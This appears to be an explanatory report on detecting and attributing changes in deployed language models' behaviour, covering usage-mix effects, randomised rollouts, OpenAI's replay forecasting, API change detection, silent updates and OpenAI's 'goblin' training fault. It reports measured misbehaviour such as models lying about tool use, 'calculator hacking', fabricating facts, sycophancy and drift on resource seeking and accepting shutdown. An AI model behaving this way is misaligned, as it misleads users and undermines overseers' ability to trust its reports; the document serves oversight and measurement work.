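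A classifier that reads a whole conversation to identify its topic carries the same risk. The provider can check for it by pairing the same requests with each version's responses and seeing whether the topic labels change. Labelling only the user's opening message is safer, but it restricts the comparison to the model's first response, because from the second message on, the user is reacting to the model.

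The June edition of the index gives a real example of this split. A classifier rated from 1 to 5 how much Claude was left to decide for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when they wanted the same type of output. For instance, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median in Claude Code was a single human message. The remaining third came from a different mix of outputs.

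This usefully describes how people use the products, but the segments are types of output, which the model helps determine. If a provider used them to compare model versions, and the new version built a small app where the old one gave an explanation, the calculation would count the difference as a change in what users wanted.

### Users who choose their version

Providers often offer several models, and people choose between them according to the task. Anthropic reports in the March edition that in February 2026, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, its most capable class of models at the time, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For every extra \$10 in the hourly wage people earn for a task, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points among these users and by 2.8 points among developers using the API. A simple comparison of refusal rates between Opus and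 a cheaper model would therefore compare different kinds of work.

Counting by task removes only some of the difference in what users send to each model, because a programmer may send routine code to the cheaper model and the hardest problems to Opus. The same problem arises when a new version is initially optional and enthusiasts adopt it first.

A provider can check whether users who switched to the new version already differed from those who stayed by comparing their refusal rates in the weeks before the release, when everyone used the old version. If those who later switched had a rate of 1.5% and those who stayed had a rate of 2%, the same half-point gap after the release is no evidence that the new version refuses less. The provider could subtract the earlier gap from the later one, but this works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Assigning versions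 at random avoids the problem of users choosing their own version.

### When the model changes its users

A new model version can change who uses the product and what they ask. Some of the mix effect is then an indirect result of the model's behaviour, and better segments cannot fix this.

Suppose a new version refuses 30% of medical questions instead of 10%. Users notice and take their medical questions elsewhere, so these fall from 20% of traffic to 5%. The refusal rate for everything else stays at 1%. The overall refusal rate falls from 2.8% to 2.45%. The symmetric split gives a model effect of +2.50 points and a mix effect of −2.85 points. The model effect correctly shows that the model became more restrictive, but the larger mix effect counts as a change in users, even though the model caused it.

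If the provider wants to know whether the model responds differently to the same request, the relevant figure is the model effect of +2.50. If it wants to know the release's total effect, it must also include the part of the mix effect that the release caused. The split cannot separate that part from changes in the mix that would have happened anyway, such as those at the end of a university term.

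Users respond to what a product can do. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in the September edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that searches of databases and other sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49% of Claude.ai conversations, probably because Anthropic had added web search in March 2025. Over about eight months, the share of tasks that involved writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while fixing errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. The researchers suggest that more reliable models may have left people with fewer errors to fix. If so, a provider that counted new code and error fixing as separate segments would record an improvement in the model as a mix effect. The longer requests in WildChat may also have come from people learning what the models could do.

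The timing of a change in the counts provides some evidence of its cause. The model starts responding differently as soon as the provider switches versions, whereas users need time to notice and adapt. A model effect measured in the first days after a release is therefore less likely to include user adaptation than one measured two months later. But a slow change is not necessarily adaptation, because new features, a growing user base and seasonal patterns can also shift the counts gradually.

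### The rise in "disempowerment" in rated conversations

A study of Claude conversations from January 2026 shows how far segment counts can narrow down the cause of a real trend. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could undermine a user's own judgement. They used three main categories:

- *Reality distortion potential* means that the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, as when the model confirms a delusion.
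- *Value judgement distortion potential* means that the user hands moral judgements over to the model.
- *Action distortion potential* means that the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending messages that the model has scripted.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated each category as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but may raise the risk: treating the model as an authority, emotional attachment, dependency and vulnerability. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three main categories at that level.

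Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team studied the trend in conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps longer. The sample contained 563,612 interactions from late 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 in a typical month. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, particularly after May 2025. Moderate vulnerability increased the most among the amplifying factors and reached about 4% of interactions.

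The same grader rated the whole period, so a change of grader did not cause the rise, although the grader's errors could still have varied with each model's style. A shift between topics was not enough to explain the rise either. The six topics with the highest rates, which included mental health and personal relationships, made up a growing share of the sample, but the rates within them also rose. Both parts of the decomposition were therefore positive for these topics.

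The rise within topics is not necessarily a model effect. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to disclose vulnerability, or that more vulnerable people began to leave ratings. They also consider whether users' lives had become harder, but think this unlikely to explain such a clear trend. Better models may also have given people less reason to complain about basic failures. Suppose users rate 1,000 health conversations in a month, of which 400 contain basic failures and 50 others have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the complaints about failures, the 50 become 6.25% of 800 ratings instead of 5% of 1,000. The rate rises by a quarter, although the number of conversations with disempowerment potential is unchanged.

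The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, which is evidence that the new models contributed to it. But it continued over several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. The paper concludes that the releases cannot fully explain the rise, though new models may have changed who used Claude, who left ratings and how people behaved.

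The study also found signs that a topic's share of conversations was connected to its rate of disempowerment potential. Across about 14 months, the two had a correlation of 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. The mental health correlation could mean that more people brought the topic to Claude when it told them what they wanted to hear. Flagged conversations also received a thumbs up more often than average. But any two quantities that rise over the same year will be strongly correlated, and Sharma and colleagues point out that the pattern could arise even if users disliked such responses in every topic.

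Later evidence makes it less likely that the rise came from models becoming more flattering. Flattering agreement was the most common way conversations distorted reality, but Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that sycophancy had been declining across model generations. In a later Anthropic study, which sampled conversations from March and April 2026, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. However, extreme cases can become more common even as the average falls, and Opus 4.7 came out after the period in question. Giving old and new models the same stored requests would test the model explanation more directly.

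### The rise and fall of "directive" conversations

The Economic Index, which classifies conversations by how people work with Claude, contains a similar puzzle. In *directive* conversations, the user delegates a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In *feedback loops*, the user also delegates the task but reports back as needed. The index counts both as automation. It counts the other three categories as augmentation: learning, working on a task together (*task iteration*) and asking for feedback on one's own work (*validation*).

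The directive share rose from 27% in the first sample, from December 2024 and January 2025, to 39% in a sample of a million conversations from August 2025. Appel and colleagues offered three explanations in the September edition. Better models may have needed fewer corrections, users may have learned to trust Claude with whole tasks, or the user base may have changed.

They checked two other possible causes. The August sample was graded by a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, so they repeated the classification with Sonnet 3.7, which had graded the March data. Directive use still rose significantly, but the August automation share was 45% instead of 49%. That four-point difference is half the published rise in automation, from 41% in January to 49% in August. The directive share also rose across a wide range of occupational categories, so a change in the mix of tasks was not the main cause.

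From this, they inferred a genuine change in how people interacted with Claude. But the mix of users could have changed even if the mix of tasks did not. The category also does not separate the user's behaviour from the model's. A conversation may be directive because the user is content to delegate, or because the first answer was good enough to end it. Even perfectly chosen segments would not show which of these had changed.

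Three months later, much of the rise had disappeared. In the January edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found a directive share of 32% in a million conversations from November 13–20, 2025. The fall was again spread across many kinds of work. They concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of the trend, and suggested that new features such as file creation and persistent memory had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. They also changed the grader again, to Sonnet 4.5, though they say such changes usually have modest effects.

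The reversal counts against any explanation based only on better models or growing trust, since there is no obvious reason for model quality or trust to have fallen in three months. In the March 2026 edition, users who had been on Claude for at least six months were less directive than newer users and more likely to refine their work with Claude. Anthropic notes that this contradicts its earlier hypothesis that experienced users automate more. But the comparison covers different people at one point in time. Early adopters may have always worked this way, and those who disliked Claude may have left before six months.

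The February 2026 sample gives little support to the idea that rapid growth in the user base produced the August peak by bringing in more directive users. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, more casual users were signing up and personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations since November, yet augmentation rose from 52% to 53%. Coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, so the mix had changed in several ways at once.

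The series also has only five points in a little over a year, because every edition before June 2026 used seven-day samples. A full week balances weekdays against weekends, but it cannot show whether August 2025 was the peak of a gradual rise or an unusual week. For the June edition, Anthropic sampled conversations every day.

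## Holding requests fixed: randomised rollouts, replay and standing prompts

Segment counts can adjust only for the differences between requests that the segments capture. A provider can avoid this limit by giving both versions of a model the same kind of requests. It can assign users to versions at random, replay stored conversations, or send a standing set of prompts that never changes.

### Randomised rollouts

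In a *randomised rollout*, a program randomly assigns each user to the old or the new version, and both versions run during the same week. On average, the two groups have the same mix of languages, tasks and habits, including traits that nobody has thought to measure. Exams and news events affect both groups equally. If the refusal rates differ by more than chance allows, the new version caused the difference.

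The program should assign each user, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise a conversation could switch between versions, and each would be continuing text that the other had written. Because the program assigns users, the significance test has to allow for clustering by user.

The result is easiest to interpret in the first few days. In an earlier example, a new version refused 30% of medical questions instead of 10%, and these questions then fell from 20% of traffic to 5%. In a rollout, both groups would start with the same mix of questions, and the new version would refuse 6.8% of them and the old one 2.8%, a model effect of 4 points. Months later, after people with the new version had taken their medical questions elsewhere, it would refuse only 2.45% and look slightly less restrictive than the old one.

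The later comparison is still useful because it measures the total effect of the release, including how users reacted. A rollout can isolate that total, which segment counts cannot, because the group with the old version shows how requests would have changed without the release. If some users stop using the product, the provider should also count refusals per assigned user, including those who left. Otherwise it would be comparing only the users who stayed, and they may differ between the two groups.

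Users can adapt within a single session. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, ran an experiment with 1,893 people and OpenAI's image generators DALL-E 2 and the newer DALL-E 3. Each person had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image, without knowing which model they were using. A program scored how closely the results resembled the target, and people with DALL-E 3 came closer. The team then gave DALL-E 3 the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2. This produced 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they saw what the newer model could do.

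The even split may not apply to chatbots, since the participants were making images and competing for a bonus. But it suggests that, to isolate the model's effect, a provider should compare only the responses to each user's first message after the switch.

The experiment had a third group, whose prompts GPT-4 silently rewrote before DALL-E 3 received them. The rewriting reduced the newer model's advantage by 58%. A rollout measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the groups, so a provider that changes such software together with the model cannot tell which caused the result.

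A rollout also exposes real users to a version whose behaviour is still uncertain. The provider can start with a small share of users, but rare failures then take a long time to detect. If the new version produces 1% of 100,000 daily responses, detecting a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 responses with the usual 80% power takes about five months.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

*Replay* tests a new version on real requests before any user receives its answers. OpenAI published its method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details. A program removes identifying details from recent conversations and picks user messages from them at random. It cuts each conversation off after the chosen message and has the new model write the next response.

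An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list. AI graders then check each response for the listed categories, and the share they flag becomes the forecast for the live rate. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders with the same instructions on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. All were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from outside developers and conversations with attached files, so the rates do not describe all use of OpenAI's models. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as falsely claiming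 to have finished a task.

Nine of the harmful-content categories also have an older test, which OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. Three releases give 27 cases across these categories, and the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the older test did so in seven. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremist content, where it found none from either version and so predicted no change. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the results were closer, with replay correct in 20 and the older test in 16.

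Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before the release, then revised them after improving the method but before looking at the live results. They compared the forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A test of whether replay was better gave a p-value of 0.66, so the study does not show that replay is more accurate than assuming no change.

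That assumption is hard to improve on for categories whose rates barely change. Replay was closer for only three of the nine rates that changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but for eight of the other 11. The average score also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
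| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, but it predicted a large fall in fabricated facts when the rate rose. The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, making the live rate 21 times the forecast.

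Replay did better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later audit of replayed GPT-5.1 responses found it, so OpenAI could have learned of the problem before that release. But this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

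### Attributing a change with replay

Replay can also split a change into causes without any segments. Call the conversation up to the message that needs an answer the *context*, and let $R(m, c)$ be the category rate when model $m$ responds to contexts from the deployment of model $c$. Then

$$R(\text{new},\text{new})-R(\text{old},\text{old}) = \underbrace{R(\text{new},\text{old})-R(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{model effect}} + \underbrace{R(\text{new},\text{new})-R(\text{new},\text{old})}_{\text{context effect}}.$$

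The model effect compares the two models on the same old contexts, so the provider can measure it before the release. The context effect compares old and new contexts with the same new model, so the provider can measure it only once the new version has real users. The context effect resembles the mix effect from the earlier decomposition, but it includes some of the model's influence because the new contexts contain the new model's earlier replies.

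Both effects are differences in rates between sets of replayed responses. Live rates can differ from replayed rates because the test environment does not perfectly reproduce the live one. An example with invented refusal rates shows how these quantities relate.

| Model | Contexts | Environment | Refusal rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Live | 2.1% | |
| Old | Old | Replay | 2.0% | −0.1 (mismatch) |
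| New | Old | Replay | 2.6% | +0.6 (model effect) |
| New | New | Replay | 2.3% | −0.3 (context effect) |
| New | New | Live | 2.5% | +0.2 (mismatch) |

The live rate rose by 0.4 points, which is the sum of the four changes. If the provider had skipped the second row and compared the new model's replayed responses with the old model's live rate, it would have put the model effect at 0.5 points instead of 0.6. Replaying the old model as well takes more computing, but it removes any mismatch that affects both models equally.

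The real mismatches were much larger than in this example. Williams and colleagues measured them by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own contexts and comparing the result with its live rates. For the categories with the largest forecast errors, this mismatch contributed more to the error than the change from GPT-5.2 contexts to GPT-5.4 contexts. Without the mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that the test software generated responses differently from the live service, a problem OpenAI has since fixed.

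The published figures for hate seem to allow a rough estimate of how much of the live increase came from the change of model. Replayed rates rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, apparently on the same GPT-5.2 contexts. If the contexts were the same, the change of model added about 11 per 100,000, or about half of the live increase of 21. Changed contexts and the mismatch would account for the rest.

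The choice of stored conversations also matters, because rates change a good deal while the same model is in service. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than they changed between deployments. Among the largest changes, above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments was greater. The variation within a deployment may not have come from users, since OpenAI also updated its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives the model) and made other adjustments. Still, a provider that replays conversations from several months ago may be testing the new model on requests that are no longer typical.

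Williams and colleagues sampled traffic from a long period and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations and warned that the results reflect one point in time, because both the traffic and OpenAI's own processing change over time.

### What stored conversations leave out

Stored contexts contain the old model's replies. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form, the old model refuses, and the user explains the request again. In the replay, the new model has to respond to the second message, which the user might never have sent if the new model had answered the first. The new model may also copy the earlier refusal. The forecast therefore describes how the new model continues the old model's conversations, but after release it will mostly continue its own. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues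 found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. A provider can avoid the problem by replaying only opening messages, but it would then miss faults that appear later in a conversation.

Tool calls are harder to reproduce, because a coding agent may make hundreds of them in one session and each result depends on files and websites that may since have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems would risk the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another AI model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. At first, a model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one was wrong only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to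 the 50% expected from guessing.

Replay also requires more user data than counting does. The provider has to keep the text of conversations, and machines process it at least twice, when the new model responds and when the grader labels the response. Realistic tools may also require the user's files. OpenAI removes identifying details automatically and reports only aggregate results. But a provider that deletes conversations quickly, or promises that no machine will interpret them, cannot use replay on them.

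Public conversations avoid this problem and let outsiders run the same test. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. Forecasts from these conversations differed from the live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. This loss of accuracy is fairly small given how much the use of AI has changed since the WildChat conversations took place in 2023 and 2024.

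Errors differ greatly between categories. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat with five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The replay reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live one, even though the conversations predate the behaviour. But errors for the six categories most closely related to agents and tools were about 37 times as large as for the others. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they give a model few chances to misreport a long task. Outsiders also usually lack access to the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether it is being deceptive. Without it, the average error for such behaviours rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

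### Standing prompts

Testing with a standing set of prompts requires no user data. The tester chooses the prompts once, sends them to the model at intervals and compares the answers, as in the behavioural shift auditing test. Customers and regulators can do this through an API without the provider's help.

An early example is a study of ChatGPT by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, first published in 2023. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the study also measured how often one version contradicted itself when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Without such figures, a small difference between versions is hard to interpret.

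Broad tests of this kind are expensive to repeat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost \$5 a day. Later methods reduce the cost by testing only whether the model has changed, not how well it performs.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of repeated answers. Their test collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as a commercial service and the original model, or one service at two different times. For each pair of answers to a prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same character. The distance between sources $A$ and $B$ is

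$$D = \bar k_{AA} + \bar k_{BB} - 2\,\bar k_{AB},$$

where $\bar k_{AA}$ and $\bar k_{BB}$ are the average numbers of matches between two answers from the same source, and $\bar k_{AB}$ is the average between answers from different sources. If both sources run the same model, answers match as often between sources as within them, and $D$ is close to zero.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced text that differed from the output of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Requests for code and general chat revealed more differences than requests to continue a Wikipedia paragraph. Different text does not necessarily mean worse answers. On coding problems, the size of the difference in text explained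 only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed.

Chauvin and colleagues' method needs even less text. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Every hour, the method sends the single letter "x", requests one token and records these logarithms. They fluctuate even when the model has not changed, because other requests the server is processing at the same time affect the calculation. The test therefore averages each token's value over many requests and checks whether the averages have changed by more than chance would explain.

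In experiments with small open models, this was enough to detect a single step of further training. The team also monitored 189 commercial services for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. The team could not tell what had changed. Two of the companies it contacted did not reply, and two said they could not share details. Only 23% of the services it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities.

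*Border inputs* remove the need for probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts to which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. How often the model then picks token $A$ over token $B$ depends on the temperature $T$, a setting that controls how random its choices are:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)/T}}$$

Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the scores the model gives to the two tokens. If the scores are equal, each token has a 50% chance at any temperature. If an update then raises $A$'s score by 0.05, the chance of $A$ rises to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at 0.01. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can therefore cause an obvious change in its answers.

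The method finds such prompts by sending many short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This worked for 78% of 131 services. In a separate trial, the team checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

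The next table compares the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The detection score is the chance that a test rates a slightly altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%. The border-input figures come from a later study with a somewhat different set of altered models.

| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 88% | \$332 |
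| Model Equality Testing | 67% | \$146 |
| Border inputs | 90% | \$2.20 |
| Log-probability tracking | 92% | \$0.14 |

The cheap methods can raise an alarm about a harmless software update, and they cannot show whether the model has become more deceptive or started refusing more often. They can also miss faults that affect only part of the traffic. A 2025 bug at Anthropic initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If requests had been sent to the faulty servers at random, a check that made one request an hour would have reached them about once every five days.

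Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, is closer to counting output categories. It has 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests. The first two sets include six wordings of each question. An AI classifier labels each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the aligned share. To find out how much of the drift is noise, Kaplan ran the full set twice on each model. On the resource-seeking questions, the two rounds differed by a statistically significant amount for 2 of 40 model configurations, the 5% expected by chance.

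The smallest change the instrument can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before answering, this was about 3 percentage points on the questions about seeking resources. It was 6.5 to 11 points with reasoning off or when Kaplan tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these limits would take four times as many questions, so the instrument suits large shifts in common behaviours, not failures that occur once in 10,000 responses.

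Kaplan then trained copies of Qwen on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared them with a copy trained only on correct advice. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the trained model's aligned share fell by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which was within the noise, and by 30.4 points with reasoning off. A standing set of prompts run only at the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed nearly all of the change, but users who switched reasoning off would have encountered it. A single overall score could also have missed it. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, the combined score did not change, although responses to the questions about seeking resources shifted clearly.

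These were small models that Kaplan had altered deliberately, so ordinary updates may have different effects. The questions also look like test questions, and Kaplan could not rule out that the model recognised them as tests and behaved differently, although those that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. OpenAI's replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic.

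Any fixed set also leaves out most of what users ask. If a new version began refusing questions about a medicine that no prompt mentions, its answers to the standing set could stay the same while its live refusal rate rose. Adding new prompts keeps the set relevant, but the provider has to keep the old ones as well, or the change in prompts will introduce a mix effect.

### Undisclosed updates

Outsiders run these tests partly because a model can change without its name changing. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

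Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, used public documents and ordinary API access to examine what nine model developers disclose about such changes. They did not test for changes themselves. They define a *silent update* as a change that materially affects what users experience but that the provider does not publicly disclose. It may involve the model, its system prompt, a safety classifier or the rule that decides which model receives a request.

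All nine developers offer model names with dates or version numbers, but only five document how customers can stay on one fixed version. Two publish a list of the version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` for 19 months while the model behind it changed through ten publicly documented releases, so a customer who monitored only the name would not have noticed the changes. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot disclose which exact version it uses.

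Most of the nine publish detailed safety results, but none give outsiders a way to verify that they are using the model those results describe. Abraham and Bucknall argue that such verification is technically possible for at least some services. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can later check that it is identical to the one they tested.

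They propose requiring developers to update their documentation when answers to a large standing set of prompts drift beyond a specified limit. Outsiders could run similar checks, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for disclosure, explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking.

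## Finding the cause of a shift, and shifts that counts miss

A provider may know that its model has changed without knowing why. Counts can narrow the search, because a behaviour that occurs mostly in one segment is often related to that segment. But the cause is usually in the training, software or settings, which the counts do not describe. Some changes also do not alter any count, so there is no alarm to prompt a search.

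### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced an odd habit of its models to a mistake in training. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI presumably still had older responses to search, since measuring a rise requires the earlier rate.

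The numbers did not look alarming at the time. They rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then found that most of the mentions came from one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The instructions for this "Nerdy" personality were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The table applies those shares to an invented total of 1,000 mentions in a million responses.

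| Traffic | Responses | Mentions | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 667 | 26.7 |
| Everything else | 975,000 | 333 | 0.34 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Total without Nerdy | 1,000,000 | 342 | 0.34 |

The rate of goblin mentions under the Nerdy setting was about 78 times the rate elsewhere. Retiring the setting would cut total mentions by about two-thirds, without any change to the trained model, if its former users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else. They might not if fans of fantasy games were more likely to choose Nerdy. OpenAI retired the setting in mid-March 2026 and mentions fell, so anyone watching only the overall rate could have concluded that the model was mostly fixed.

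The setting's instructions did not mention goblins, so OpenAI looked for the cause in training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that did not. One of the scores, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, was higher for attempts containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Comparing attempts at the same task ruled out differences between tasks as the explanation.

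This explained the goblins under Nerdy but not those elsewhere. OpenAI then tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. Based on the table's figures, a doubling would add about 27 mentions per 1,000 responses under Nerdy but only 0.34 elsewhere, and the smaller increase would be easy to overlook. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training. It also found many creature words in the sample responses it used to train GPT-5.5. Models write some of these samples, so a habit rewarded in one round of training can end up in the training data for the next.

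GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Counting mentions by setting had correctly shown that most came from Nerdy, but removing that setting did not stop them. OpenAI has since dropped the faulty score and filtered creature words out of its training data.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such a habit spreads. They trained two small open models to say "goblin" under one of 15 system prompts and then tested them under the others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but when it was one of some more unusual prompts, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt. Across four trained behaviours, the behaviour tended to spread less when the model's internal state under the training prompt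 was further from its state with no added prompt. The correlation between this distance and how narrowly the behaviour was confined was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. These models learned from written examples rather than scores, so the experiments do not reproduce OpenAI's case, but they give a provider reason to check every segment after finding a fault in one.

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, as Willison (2026) quotes it, bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". An instruction can lower a count while the underlying tendency remains. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. With an instruction in its system prompt to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. A provider that adds such an instruction should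 keep measuring the model without it, because the next change of prompt may bring the behaviour back.

OpenAI does not say in its post whether employees read users' conversations during the investigation. Much of the work would not have required it, because a program can search for a word, the system already records which personality a user has chosen, and the comparison that exposed the faulty score used text from training. But a person or a program must have examined words in context, since OpenAI reports that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

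### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

Anthropic's privacy limits on reading conversations made it harder to investigate the three infrastructure bugs of August and September 2025, though Anthropic doesn't estimate how much time the limits added. Anthropic says the more fundamental problem was that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect users' complaints to its recent changes.

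The first bug, which sent requests to the wrong servers, began on August 5. Software that Anthropic deployed on August 25 and 26 introduced the other two. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to this change, and it began deploying the fix on September 4. A daily count of some visible fault, separated by server type, might have made the connection obvious without anyone reading a conversation.

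Such a count would need to cover users as well as responses. Even in the worst hour, only 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server during the incident. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first.

Reading conversations might not have helped much with another of the bugs. A fault in the compiler for Google's AI chips sometimes made Claude discard the most probable next word. This depended on how many requests the chip was processing together and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. Anthropic exposed the fault when it removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been masking it.

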